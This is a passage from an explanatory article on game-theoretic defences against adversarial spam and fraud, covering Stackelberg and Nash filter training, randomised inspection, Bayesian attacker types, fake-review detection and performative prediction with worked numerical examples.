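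The largest problems in the tests had 30,000 features. With 15,000 samples and one entry in 1,000 nonzero, the cone program took 1,082 seconds in the 2022 tests and the Krylov method took 0.24 seconds. Wei and colleagues ran a problem of the same size and sparsity on a newer computer, where their method took 26 seconds and the Krylov method took about 1 second. Their method was faster when only one entry in 10,000 was nonzero, at 0.7 seconds against 1.3. At that sparsity, a message from a vocabulary of 30,000 words would contain three of them. With the same sparsity but 90,000 samples, the Krylov method was again the faster of the two, at 2.8 seconds against 9.0.

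Even the narrow advantage is uncertain. On the newer computer, the cone program ran more than twice as fast as in 2022, but the Krylov method took more than four times as long on problems of the same size and sparsity. The two groups may have set up the Krylov method differently. A provider choosing a method today has good reason to try the older one first.

Wei and colleagues say that their algorithm finds the global optimum, but their proof seems to have a gap. They show that the algorithm approaches points on the sphere where the slope of the cost is zero, but then treat every such point as a global optimum, which isn't true in general. For example, on an ellipse that is wider than it is tall, the closest point to a spot just above the centre is the top. The bottom is also closer than the points next to it, so it is a local optimum but not the global one. According to the 2022 paper, one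 of its two solvers can also stop at a point that is only locally best. In practice, the 2026 method came within 0.01% of the cone program's cost on the real data sets. Wei and colleagues also say that its speed can depend on a setting the user must choose.

Finding the best filter reduced error in a test on real data with a simulated attacker. The data covered 1,599 red wines with 11 chemical measurements each. A simulated winery tried to raise all ratings below 6 to 6 or, in a harsher version, all ratings below 8 to 8. The global methods of 2020 and 2021 had the lowest average error, ahead of both ordinary ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) and Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 approach, which can stop at a local optimum.

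None of the three papers includes a test of these algorithms on spam. The email provider's collection in the 2011 tests had 541,713 word features, 18 times as many as the largest problem in those papers.

### Following the slope instead

Most Stackelberg games have no such formula. The learner can still improve its model step by step if it can calculate how its cost changes once the attacker has responded.

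Naveiro and Ríos Insua illustrate the idea with a small game. The defender picks a number a, and the attacker sees it and picks b. The defender's cost is 7a + b², and the attacker's best response is b = a. A defender who accounts for this response minimizes 7a + a², which is lowest at a = −3.5. If the defender treated b as fixed instead, the cost would have a constant slope of 7 in a, and the defender would keep lowering a forever.

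If there is no formula for the attacker's best response, the defender can simulate an attacker who improves the attack in many small steps. The defender's choice affects the result through every step, and the defender can add up these effects with the chain rule. Naveiro and Ríos Insua describe two ways of doing this. The *backward* method stores all the intermediate attacks and then works from the last to the first. Its running time barely depends on how many values the players control, but it needs a lot of memory if the attack is large or takes many steps. The *forward* method saves memory by updating the derivatives during the attack instead of storing the earlier steps, but its running time grows in proportion to the number of values the attacker can change.

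One experiment applied the backward method to data on 4,898 white wines. In it, a rival brand wants every wine to be rated 0 and can alter the measurements. Two thirds of the wines were used for training, so the attacker controlled almost 36,000 numbers, which made the forward method impractical. Training took 132 seconds on average. As the attacker's penalty for changing the data fell, the error of ordinary ridge regression rose, while that of the game-trained model hardly changed.

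As in the simulated Nash tests, the attacker had exactly the costs the learner had assumed. The losses were also squared, so the test was very close to the games the later algorithms solve directly.

The method requires the attacker to have a single best response to every model, and the simulation must run long enough to get close to that response. If the simulation stops early, the learner trains against a weaker attack than the one it will face. The learner's search can also end at a local optimum. In the wine test, Naveiro and Ríos Insua started the search from 20 random points, and every run converged within 150 rounds.

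## Randomised filters and attackers with unknown costs

A spammer with a test account can eventually work out how a fixed filter treats any message. If the provider instead chooses at random how to filter each message, the spammer can learn only the odds of each outcome. Game theorists call a single definite choice a *pure strategy* and a random choice with set probabilities a *mixed strategy*. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* notes that spammers randomise too, for example by padding spam with random dictionary words.

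The provider is uncertain too, because it doesn't know what the spammer earns. But computing either the Nash or the Stackelberg filter requires the attacker's costs as an input.

### Checking some of the mail

Suppose a spammer has broken into a customer's account, which also sends ordinary mail every day. Each day the spammer decides whether to add a batch of spam, and the provider, who is the learner, decides whether to give the day's mail a deep check, for example by opening every link on an isolated computer. A check costs the provider 1 and catches any spam. Missing a batch costs it 10. The spammer gains 4 if the provider doesn't check and loses 6 if it does. The table lists the provider's cost first.

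| | Send spam | Send nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Check | 1, 6 | 1, 0 |
| Don't check | 10, −4 | 0, 0 |

No pair of pure strategies is stable here. If the provider always checks, the spammer stops sending spam. The provider then has no reason to check, and once it stops checking, the spammer has a reason to start again.

The game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. If the provider checks with probability c, the spammer expects to gain 4(1 − c) − 6c from sending, which is zero when c = 0.4. If the spammer sends with probability s, leaving the mail unchecked costs the provider 10s on average, which equals the cost of a check when s = 0.1. So in equilibrium the provider checks on 40% of days and the spammer sends on 10% of days. The provider's average cost is 1 a day, and the spammer breaks even on average.

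A player is willing to mix only if both options cost the same, and whether they do depends on the other player's probability. Each side's mix therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. Suppose the spam becomes more attractive to readers, and the gain from an unchecked batch rises from 4 to 9. The provider now has to check on 60% of days to keep the spammer indifferent, but the spam rate stays at 10% because the provider's costs haven't changed. The provider therefore can't tell from the spam rate alone how lucrative spam has become. If a missed batch costs the provider 20 instead of 10, the spam rate falls to 5% and the check rate stays the same.

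The provider does better if it can commit to a check rate and let the spammer learn it. At just over 40%, sending loses money on average, so the spammer stops and the provider's cost falls from 1 to about 0.4 a day. If the spammer's gain is 9, the provider has to check just over 60% of the time, and its cost is about 0.6. Committing to a pure strategy would not help, because checking every day costs 1 and never checking costs 10.

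### The case for checking every day

A provider that checks every day has a cost of 1, whatever the spammer does. Checking every day is its min-max strategy, since any lower check rate would lead to a higher cost against a spammer who sent every day. The provider's average cost at the Nash equilibrium is also 1.

The Nash mix has no such guarantee. Checking on 40% of days costs 0.4 + 6s, where s is the fraction of days on which the spammer sends. That is 1 if they send on 10% of days but 6.4 if they send every day. Aumann and Maschler (1972) discussed games like this in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*. If the equilibrium's expected cost is no lower than the cost a player can guarantee with another strategy, it is hard to see why they should risk playing the equilibrium strategy.

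Checking every day isn't an equilibrium, because the spammer would stop and the provider would then be tempted to check less. That is the usual reply, but it doesn't give a provider choosing today a reason to prefer 40%. A provider that can commit does have a reason to check less than every day, because its cost is then 0.4 instead of 1.

The mixed strategy in the spy game of Dritsoula and colleagues doesn't have this weakness, because the defender gains whatever a spy loses by getting caught. In the inspection example, the spammer loses 6 when caught, but the provider doesn't gain that 6.

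It is unclear whether real attackers randomise in the right proportions. Dritsoula and colleagues point to studies of professional sport, where players seem to mix roughly as the theory predicts, presumably from experience rather than calculation. A mix can also describe a population. If there are many spammers and one in ten sends on a given day, the provider faces the same odds as it would against a single spammer who sends with probability one in ten, even if no individual spammer chooses at random.

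### A random threshold for catching spies

Dritsoula and colleagues show how the defender in the spy game should randomise the threshold, the number of attacks at which it flags an intruder. In their main example, one intruder in five is a spy. A spy gains 1 per attack, up to 100 attacks, and loses 120 if flagged. The defender loses 140 for each false alarm. The other intruders have 100 opportunities to attack and take each one with 20% probability, so they usually attack about 20 times.

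The spy has to be indifferent between making one more attack and stopping. The extra attack earns 1, so it must raise the chance of losing 120 by 1/120. The defender does this by giving each threshold in a certain range a probability of 1/120.

With these numbers, the formulas give thresholds from 24 to 100. These 77 thresholds have a total probability of 64%, and the defender flags nobody the other 36% of the time. A spy who attacks 60 times gets caught with probability 37/120 and earns 60 − 37 = 23 on average. Any other number of attacks from 23 to 100 also earns 23 on average.

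The spy imitates ordinary users, but only the most active ones. The spy chooses each count above 23 with about 4.7 times the probability that an ordinary user does. This makes the defender's expected gain from flagging an intruder with that count equal to the expected cost of a false alarm.

In this solution, a spy who attacks 100 times escapes detection 36% of the time, although ordinary users practically never attack that often. Dritsoula and colleagues call this somewhat counterintuitive. If the defender always flagged 100 attacks, no spy would make that many, and flagging would produce only very rare false alarms. Even these matter in an exact equilibrium, but a real defender could flag everyone with 100 attacks and lose almost nothing.

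The thresholds change only in steps as the false-alarm cost changes. In this example, any cost from about 115 to 158 leads to the same thresholds and the same earnings for the spy. Dritsoula and colleagues found similar steps in their own tests and concluded that an attacker needs only a rough idea of the defender's false-alarm cost.

The method also works when an attack has many features, with the threshold applied to the attacker's reward. If there are ten possible attacks, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose which to flag, but the defender only needs to consider 11: flagging none, the most rewarding one, the two most rewarding, and so on up to all ten. A logistic filter separates the classes with a boundary of a fixed shape, which may not match the attacker's rewards however well the defender trains it. Spam is still an exception, because a blocked message earns nothing.

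### Filters with random weights

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) adds random choices to the Nash prediction game. The learner chooses the mean and spread of a bell curve for each word weight, and the weight is a random draw from that curve. The attacker does the same for every feature of every message. Each player minimises their expected cost.

The learner is a support vector machine. It can use the ordinary hinge loss because averaging over a bell curve smooths out the loss's sharp corner. The researchers prove that an equilibrium exists, but not that there is only one. They could have guaranteed a single equilibrium by raising the penalties on large weights and on rewriting, but they argue that this might be counterproductive, because it would limit the filter or train it against an attacker who hardly changes anything.

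In the spam test, the researchers trained filters on 1,000 messages at a time from TREC 2007, using 1,000 words as features. The simulated attacker knew the filter and could change a limited number of words in each spam message, starting with those with the largest weights. They measured how much spam each filter caught when it blocked 1% of legitimate mail.

With no attack, four filters did about equally well: the randomised filter, the Nash support vector machine, an ordinary support vector machine and a min-max filter based on work by Globerson and Roweis. As the attacker changed more words, only the randomised and min-max filters did better than the ordinary support vector machine. A test on 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless PDF files gave a similar result, except that the randomised and min-max filters caught slightly less malware when there was no attack. The attacker in the PDF test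 could only add material to a file, because removing material might break the malware.

This attacker didn't follow the cost formula that either Nash method assumes, so the test gives some idea of what happens when the assumed costs are wrong. The Nash filter lost its advantage, while the min-max filter did about as well as the randomised one. But the researchers tuned every method's settings against the same kind of attack on separate mail, and a provider wouldn't know the attack in advance.

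Randomness probably doesn't explain the randomised filter's success. The attacker in the test knew the filter, so the filter gained nothing from being unpredictable. The game also gives neither player a reason to randomise, because each player's cost is convex in their own choice. Suppose a spam message has a single feature, x = 1, and the learner's cost is the hinge loss plus ½w². A weight of 1 has a cost of 0.5. A coin toss between weights of 0 and 2 has the same average weight but an average cost of 1.5. At equilibrium, both players would therefore make their bell curves as narrow as the rules allow.

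The researchers think the filter held up because its weights were more even, which forced the attacker to change more words. They also capped the size of the average weights and tuned the cap along with the other settings. A cap stops a filter from relying on a few words, so the cap may have mattered more than the randomness. The researchers leave open how using probability distributions contributes to the result.

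### A game over fake reviews

Review sites have their own spammers, who post fake reviews to raise a product's rating. Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, trained a detector called Nash-Detect to limit what these spammers achieve. They measure the effect of fake reviews on revenue with a formula based on earlier research on Yelp:

0.035 × (change in the average rating) + 0.036 × (change in the average rating from elite accounts)

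Suppose a product has a baseline revenue of 1 and 40 ratings averaging 3. Four of those ratings come from elite accounts, which belong to established reviewers, and they also average 3. A five-star review from a new account raises the overall average by about 0.05 and revenue by 0.0017. The same review from an elite account also raises the elite average by 0.4, and the total increase in revenue is 0.016, over nine times as much.

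A detector can therefore catch most fake reviews and still miss the ones that most affect revenue. For most detectors that Dou and colleagues tested, raising the share of fake reviews caught from 0 to 80% barely reduced the effect on revenue. Their game is zero-sum, because the site tries to minimise the same revenue effect that the spammer tries to maximise. The game leaves out the spammer's cost of obtaining elite accounts.

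The spammer in the game can post in five ways. Four use elite accounts and differ in which kinds of detector they are meant to avoid, and the fifth uses new accounts that post once each. The site has five existing detectors and removes the 1% of reviews that look most suspicious. The table shows how each attack affects revenue in Yelp's Chicago review data, presumably summed over all the products the spammer targets. Fraudar is a detector that looks for dense clusters of accounts and products.

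| Attack | Effect against Fraudar | Effect against the other four detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Elite accounts, avoiding detectors that combine behaviour and links | 1.42 | 4.89 to 4.91 |
| Elite accounts, avoiding dense clusters | 4.90 | 4.90 to 4.91 |
| Elite accounts, avoiding detectors of suspicious behaviour | 3.07 | 4.90 to 4.91 |
| Elite accounts chosen at random | 4.90 | 4.90 to 4.91 |
| New accounts, one review each | 0.58 | 0.53 to 0.59 |

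Fraudar does well against the first attack, but a spammer who knows the site uses Fraudar can switch to another attack and achieve as much as they could against any other detector.

Nash-Detect combines the five detectors by weighting their suspicion scores. In each of the 50 training rounds, the spammer picks an attack at random for every product, favouring attacks that have worked well so far. The site then adjusts the weights so that the most damaging reviews it missed would look more suspicious.

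The spammer plays a mixed strategy in training, but the site doesn't. Its finished detector is a fixed weighted combination of scores, so a spammer who knew the weights could predict what it would remove. Dou and colleagues report that training stabilises, but they don't prove that it reaches an equilibrium.

In the final tests, the spammer used new sets of accounts on the same products and chose evenly among the five attacks. On two of the three Yelp data sets, Nash-Detect allowed less damage on average than the single detectors or an equally weighted combination of them. On the third, Fraudar alone did better. Dou and colleagues think this is because more of the test accounts there had over 100 reviews, and such accounts form large clusters that Fraudar finds easily. An even mix of attacks is an easier test than the attack that works best against the finished detector, so these results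 are weak evidence about Nash-Detect's worst case.

### When the spammer's gain is unknown

So far, the provider in the inspection example has known that an unchecked batch earns the spammer 4. Suppose instead that the provider thinks 4 and 9 are equally likely, while the spammer knows the true figure. The two are now playing a *Bayesian game*, in which at least one player has private information, their *type*, and the other player has a probability distribution over the possible types. In a *Bayesian equilibrium*, each type of spammer chooses a best response, and the provider minimises its average cost over the types.

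If both sides choose at once, the provider checks on 60% of days. A spammer who gains 4 never sends, and one who gains 9 sends on 20% of days. The provider doesn't know which type it faces, so it still expects spam on 10% of days, and its cost is still 1. If the provider can commit to a checking rate in advance, it checks on just over 60% of days, which deters both types and lowers its cost to about 0.6.

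If the provider uses only the average gain, 6.5, and ignores the uncertainty, it will check about 52% of the time. This deters the spammer who gains 4, but the one who gains 9 can expect to make 1.2 a day and so sends every day. The provider's average cost is 0.52 for the checks and 2.4 for the missed spam, or 2.92 in total. This is nearly five times the cost of checking just over 60% of the time.

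Deterring only the less profitable spammer makes sense if the other type is very rare. Checking just over 40% of the time costs about 0.4 + 6q, where q is the probability that the spammer gains 9. This is less than 0.6 only if q is below 1 in 30.

### Bayesian filters

The same idea works for filters with many weights. *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, by Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), proposed *Bayesian regression games*. As with the wine ratings, the attacker wants the predicted number to be close to a target. The learner doesn't know how much the attacker cares about each message, so it has a probability distribution, the *prior*, over the attacker's message weights. The attacker's strategy is a rule for rewriting the mail for every possible set of message weights.

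Treating attackers with different costs as one average attacker can be as misleading here as in the inspection game. Suppose a spam message has a score of 1, the attacker wants it to be 0, and both the loss and the manipulation cost are squared. If the filter's weight vector has length 1 and the attacker gives the message's loss a weight of c, the best rewriting lowers the score to 1/(1 + c). If c is equally likely to be 0 or 10, half of the spam stays at 1 and the other half falls to 0.09. An attacker with the average weight of 5 would lower all of it to 0.17, a score that neither type of attacker produces.

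*A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) states that the 2013 work gave conditions for a unique equilibrium only for quadratic costs, and did not prove that its algorithm converges. The 2021 paper extends the theory to other convex and smooth costs, including the logistic loss.

They use a *variational inequality*, which expresses the idea that no player can improve by moving in any allowed direction. Let p* be the equilibrium choices of both players and g the pseudo-gradient (the players' slopes) from the Nash game. Then

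g(p*) · (p − p*) ≥ 0 for every allowed p

In a Bayesian game, p contains the filter and a separate rewriting of the mail for each type of attacker. With ten types, the learner has to find one filter and ten rewritings. If the types form a continuous range, the inequality has infinitely many unknowns. When the attacker has a squared loss, a formula gives each type's rewriting, and the learner can search for the filter using random samples of possible attackers.

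Guo and colleagues tested this version on Spambase, a public collection of emails. They trained on 500 messages, tested on another 500, and repeated this for ten random splits. They compared their method with the 2013 algorithm, ordinary ridge regression, and a Nash filter that treats the attacker's average weights as certain. The Nash filter and ridge regression had fairly low errors when the attackers were similar but did badly when the attackers varied widely. The new method also did better than the 2013 algorithm.

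The attackers in these tests came from the same distribution that the Bayesian learner had assumed, so the results show the benefit of allowing for uncertainty when the learner's prior is right, but not when it is wrong. The tests also measured errors in the predicted numbers rather than how much spam got through.

Dritsoula and colleagues note that their spy game would also change considerably with more than one type of strategic attacker. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) studied this case in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* and showed that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's objective can still restrict itself to a family of threshold rules with few parameters.

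### What the spammer knows about the provider

A Bayesian equilibrium requires the spammer to know the provider's prior over spammer types. In the inspection example, the spammer who gains 9 sends on 20% of days because the provider considers the two types equally likely. If the provider thought only a quarter of spammers were of this type, that type would send on 40% of days. The theory assumes that the prior is *common knowledge*, meaning that both sides know it, know that the other knows it, and so on, but real spammers cannot know what a provider believes about their income.

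Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks (2009) dropped this assumption in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*. The provider analyses the problem only from its own side, assigning probabilities to the spammer's possible gains, losses and beliefs and working out what the spammer would do in each case. This gives a probability for each possible attack, and the provider picks the response with the lowest average cost.

For example, suppose the provider knows that the spammer gains 4 if spam goes unchecked and loses 6 if it is checked, but not what check rate the spammer expects. The provider thinks the spammer's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The spammer sends if the estimate is below 40%, so the chance of spam is one half. Leaving the mail unchecked would cost the provider 5 on average, so it should check. If the provider instead thinks the estimate lies between 38% and 78%, the chance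 of spam is only 5%. Leaving the mail unchecked would then cost 0.5 on average, so the provider should not check.

The answer in each case is a pure strategy, because the provider no longer needs to keep the spammer indifferent. But a provider that skipped the check every day would rely on its reputation, and the spammer's estimate of the chance of a check would fall once a few batches got through. The approach also replaces the assumption of common knowledge with guesses about the spammer's beliefs, which may be harder to verify than guesses about income.

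### Learning the type from behaviour

A provider that deals with the same spammer for a long time can learn from what the spammer does. In the two-type example, it could lower its check rate to just over 40% for a day and see whether checks or user complaints turn up any spam. A spammer who gains 4 would stay away, while one who gains 9 would send.

If the spammer gains 9, this experiment raises the provider's cost that day from 0.6 to about 6.4. If the spammer gains 4, it lowers the provider's cost by 0.2 that day and every day afterwards. When both types are equally likely, the experiment reduces the provider's expected total cost only if the contest lasts more than 29 days.

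A patient spammer can also spoil the experiment. One who gains 9 could stay away on the test day, so that the provider concludes the lower check rate is enough. Sending would then earn them about 3 a day on average, until the provider noticed its mistake. The experiment only works if the spammer cares only about that day's profit, as Brückner assumes, or doesn't realise that it is a test.

Attackers who follow a fixed pattern, such as automated scripts, are easier to learn about. Dritsoula and colleagues suggest that a defender might start by identifying these attackers and then use the equilibrium strategy against the rest.

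### When the assumed costs are wrong

In the inspection game, underestimating the spammer's gain is much worse for the provider than overestimating it. A provider that assumes a gain of 4 when it is really 9 checks just over 40% of the time, deters nobody and has a cost of about 6.4. If it assumes 9 when the gain is really 4, it checks just over 60% of the time and its cost is only 0.2 higher than necessary. This suggests choosing a check rate somewhat higher than the best estimate of the gain requires.

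Mistakes about what the other side knows also matter. Dritsoula and colleagues simulated a defender who counts attacks on a valuable server, then adds a second feature, how often an intruder's connections fail. The defender did much better as long as the attacker didn't know about the new feature. When the attacker found out and the defender didn't realise this, part of the benefit disappeared. When both sides were informed, the defender still did better than with one feature, but the benefit was much smaller than at first. A provider that measures a new feature's value before spammers notice it will therefore overestimate its long-term value.

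Falling back on min-max makes sense when a large enough share of attackers can't be deterred. Let ε be the probability that the spammer sends whatever the check rate. They might be a vandal, have an unexpectedly high income or simply not know about the checks. If everyone else stays away, a provider that checks with probability c pays

c + 10(1 − c)ε

Checking every day costs 1, which is (1 − c)(1 − 10ε) more than checking occasionally, so occasional checks are cheaper if ε is below 10% and daily checks are cheaper if it is above. This threshold is the same for every check rate that deters the others, because it depends only on the cost of a check and the cost of a missed batch. The provider therefore doesn't need to know what the undeterred spammers earn, only whether they make up more than a tenth of the total.

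A provider that doesn't know whether ε is above or below 10% might also reasonably check every day, since its cost would be at most 0.6 higher than with the best check rate for a gain of 4. The guarantee adds little cost here because a deep check catches all the spam and never blocks a legitimate message. Worst-case training had a larger drawback in the image tests of Ehrenberg and colleagues, where it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures.

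## Repeated retraining and the question of who moves first

The games so far need an estimate of what the spammer wants. Filter operators often take a simpler approach and retrain the filter on recent mail whenever it gets worse. They don't have to model the spammer, because the next batch of mail reflects the spammer's reaction. But repeated retraining may never converge, and if it does, it may not converge to the best filter.

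### A telltale word

Suppose a filter relies on one telltale word, such as "pills", and gives it a weight q between 0 and 1. The word's usefulness u measures how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail. Spammers avoid the word more as its weight rises, so on average u = 1 − 0.25q. The provider's cost is

−uq + ½q²

where the first term is the benefit of catching spam and the second is the usual penalty on large weights.

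A provider that retrains on the latest mail treats the usefulness u as fixed, so its cost is lowest at q = u. If the provider starts with q = 1, the usefulness falls to 0.75, so the next filter has q = 0.75. Spammers then use the word a little more, which raises the usefulness to 0.8125, and the next weight is also 0.8125. The weights approach 0.8, where the usefulness is also 0.8 and retraining changes nothing. The cost there is −0.32.

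A provider that anticipates the spammers' reaction substitutes 1 − 0.25q for u. Its cost becomes −q + 0.75q², which is lowest at q = 2/3, where it is −0.333. Retraining would undo this choice, because the usefulness at q = 2/3 is 0.833 and a provider that refits the filter raises the weight to match. The cost drops to −0.347 until the spammers react, and then rises to −0.3125.

### Stable and optimal filters

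*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of models that change the data they are later used on. Its examples include cases with no attacker. For instance, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let D(w) be the distribution of mail that arrives once the provider has deployed the filter w, and let R(v, w) be the average loss of filter w on mail from D(v). A filter w\* is *performatively stable* if

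R(w\*, w\*) ≤ R(w\*, w) for every filter w

and *performatively optimal* if

R(w\*, w\*) ≤ R(w, w) for every filter w

A stable filter is the best one for the mail that senders write in response to it, so a provider that retrains on that mail gets the same filter back. An optimal filter has the lowest cost after the senders have reacted. In the telltale example, q = 0.8 is stable and q = 2/3 is optimal.

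If D(w) is the attacker's best response to w, a stable filter and its mail form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best response to the other. Retraining, if it converges, therefore reaches an outcome of the game in which both sides move simultaneously. Perdomo and colleagues show that the optimal filter is the one a learner would commit to when moving first, in a Stackelberg game.

Performative prediction doesn't require a cost function for the attacker. It assumes that the data react smoothly to changes in the model, without specifying what the people behind the data want. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, identifies this as the main difference from models of strategic behaviour. This helps a provider that doesn't know how much spammers earn, but the provider must still assume that they react smoothly.

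### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues measure the strength of the reaction by a number ε, the *sensitivity*. If the provider moves the weights by a distance d, the distribution of mail may move by at most εd. (They measure this with the earth mover's distance, the average distance one would have to move the messages to turn one distribution into the other.) They prove that retraining converges to a single stable filter if

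ε < γ/β

where γ is the least curvature of the learner's loss in the weights, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the mail or the weights change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable filter by at most εβ/γ. In the telltale example, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.25, so the distance shrinks to a quarter each time.

In the paper's credit-scoring simulation, applicants shift their features from x to x − εw, just as the linear attacker in the Stackelberg game does, with ε = 1/ρ_A. If the curvature comes from the penalty on large weights, so that γ = ρ_L, the condition becomes ρ_L ρ_A > β, which looks much like the condition for a unique Nash equilibrium.

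Retraining can fail to settle if spammers react too strongly. Suppose the word's usefulness at weight q is 1 − 1.2q. At q = 1 it is −0.2, meaning the word is more common in legitimate mail than in spam, so the provider drops the weight to 0. The spammers return to the word, and its usefulness and weight both go back to 1. The provider can break this cycle by moving only halfway to the new best weight each time. Starting from 1, the next weights are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.455, close to the stable value of 0.4545. The weights also settle if the provider retrains fully but only half the spammers react between one filter and the next.

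A sudden reaction by the spammers is worse. In a variation on an example by Perdomo and colleagues, all spammers drop the word as soon as its weight reaches 0.5, so its usefulness falls from 1 to 0 at that point. No stable filter exists, and the retrained weight alternates between 1, where the cost is 0.5 once the spammers have reacted, and 0, where the cost is 0. Keeping the weight just under 0.5 would give the provider a cost of about −0.375.

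*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) surveys the convergence results since 2020. Retraining also converges, under similar assumptions, if the provider updates the filter after every message, whether it deploys each update immediately or saves up several to deploy together. Similar results exist for populations that react gradually. The guarantee is weaker for losses that aren't convex, including those of most neural networks. The updates reach a point where the slope of the loss is nearly zero on the mail the model brings about, but a very different model might do better on that same mail. Another result assumes that people react to a model's outputs instead of its weights, which is more realistic for a spammer with a test account. Its convexity requirement is also easier for neural networks to meet.

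These results are mostly theorems, with experiments on simulated reactions. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no data set that records how a real population responded to a range of deployed models. Real retraining also takes time and new labels in each round, so a provider might need months to complete a few rounds that a simulation finishes in seconds.

### Estimating the reaction

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal filters are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes as the mail changes. In the telltale example, the bound is 0.5 and the actual gap is 0.13. Using the stable filter instead of the optimal one raises the provider's cost by only 0.013. With a sensitivity of 0.9, retraining still converges, but to a weight of 0.53 with a cost of −0.139, while the best commitment is a weight of 0.36 with a cost of −0.179. It also converges much more slowly,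 because each round removes only a tenth of the remaining distance.

To find the optimal filter, the provider has to learn how the mail would change under filters it isn't using. One approach in the survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues is to deploy several filters, fit a model of the reaction, and optimise against that model. In the telltale example, two filters are enough if the provider assumes the reaction is linear. The usefulness is 0.75 at q = 1 and 0.875 at q = 0.5, which gives a slope of −0.25 and a best weight of 2/3. If the reaction isn't linear, collecting more mail won't correct the error.

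A provider that doubts its estimate can prepare for the worst reaction within some range, an idea that Kehrenberg and colleagues trace to Xue and Sun. Suppose the provider thinks the sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5. The weight with the lowest worst-case cost is 0.5, which guarantees a cost of at most −0.25, while a weight of 2/3 could have a cost as high as −0.22. If the sensitivity turns out to be 0.25, the weight of 0.5 has a cost of −0.3125, compared with −0.333 for the weight of 2/3. This is still min-max, but the provider is guarding against a plausible range of reactions rather than every message a spammer could write.

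### Weights that keep flipping

Alternating best responses can fail even when the two sides have exactly opposite aims, so the failure doesn't require mismatched costs. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear classifier and an attacker who can shift every feature of every example by a limited amount.

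Suppose a weak feature averages 0.01 in spam and −0.01 in legitimate mail, and the attacker can shift it by up to 0.02. If the filter gives it a positive weight, the attacker lowers it to −0.01 in spam and raises it to 0.01 in legitimate mail, so the retrained filter gives it a negative weight. The attacker then shifts it the other way, to 0.03 and −0.03, and the next filter makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that this happens to every feature whose average is smaller than the permitted shift. If there are enough such features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, the filter never settles. The smooth-reaction theorem doesn't apply, because the attacker reverses direction as soon as a weight changes sign.

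The game has a Nash equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same filter, which ignores the weak features. In the equilibrium constructed in the paper, the attacker shifts each weak feature by only 0.01, so that its average is zero in both classes and the filter has nothing to learn from it. A larger shift would create a new pattern for the filter to use.

Balcan and colleagues tested this on artificial data with one strong feature, which was right 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak ones. The classifier from alternating training got every unaltered example right, but the permitted shifts could make it get any of them wrong. They trained a second classifier as a learner who commits first would, by writing the attacker's best response into the cost formula as a function of the weights. It got 70% right with or without an attack. Losing 30 points of accuracy on unaltered data isn't worthwhile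 if real attackers can't shift 2,000 features at once.

A test on images of the digits 0 and 1 suggests that partial updates help here too. When the learner took one downhill step per round, alternating training did about as well under attack as the direct method. Taking more steps, which brought the learner closer to a full best response, lowered its accuracy under attack by about 10 points with two steps and almost 20 with three.

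### Keeping the old disguises

A provider can also prevent some cycles by keeping earlier attacks in the training data. Suppose spammers switch between "p1lls" and "pi11s" whenever the filter learns the current spelling. A filter trained only on last week's mail will always be one spelling behind, but a filter trained on examples of both spellings will eventually block both.

In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) turn this into a procedure that a provider can run with a simulated attacker before deploying anything.

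```
start with the original training mail
repeat
    train a filter on all the mail collected so far
    for each original spam message
        find the disguise the attacker would use against this filter
        add it to the training mail if it is new
until there are no new disguises
```

The loop must end if the number of possible disguises is finite. In the experiments it took between 5 and 20 rounds.

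When retraining ends, the training mail already contains every disguise the simulated attacker would use against the final filter. The filter's total training cost, including the penalty, is therefore at least as high as its cost under that attack, and at least as high as the cost of the best filter the provider could have committed to. This upper bound may be loose. If a message has ten disguises in the training mail, the total counts the losses on all ten, but the attacker sends only one. Li and colleagues note that removing old disguises, or giving them less weight to restore the original balance of spam and legitimate mail, would void the guarantee.

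The guarantee also depends on finding the attacker's best disguise, which is NP-hard for many attackers. Li and colleagues search by changing one feature at a time from several random starting points, so a real spammer might find a better disguise than this search does.

The simulated attacker weighs lowering the filter's score against the cost of changing the message, and sends the original if no disguise that gets through is worth its cost. On Enron emails with 30 word features, retraining did almost as well as an earlier algorithm by Li and Vorobeychik that solves the commitment problem directly but can't handle many more features than that. Retraining also worked with 2,000 features. The retrained filters performed about equally well whether the attacker's cost of making changes was low or high, while ordinary filters did badly when it was low. On unaltered images of digits, retrained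 classifiers were never much worse than ordinary ones and were sometimes better.

In some tests, the learner assumed that the attacker's cost grew exponentially with the size of the change, but the actual cost was quadratic or allowed free swaps between equivalent words. Retraining still protected the filter well. This is encouraging for a provider that has to guess the attacker's costs, although a simulated attacker with a somewhat different formula is still much closer to the learner's assumptions than a real attacker is.

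Li and colleagues also used data from an experiment in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. They were much less successful than the optimising attacker, but retraining against a model of their behaviour still improved the filter's results on the messages they wrote. Ten emails is a tiny sample, but the result supports the suspicion that computed attacks overstate how well people evade filters.

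### Letting the attacker lead

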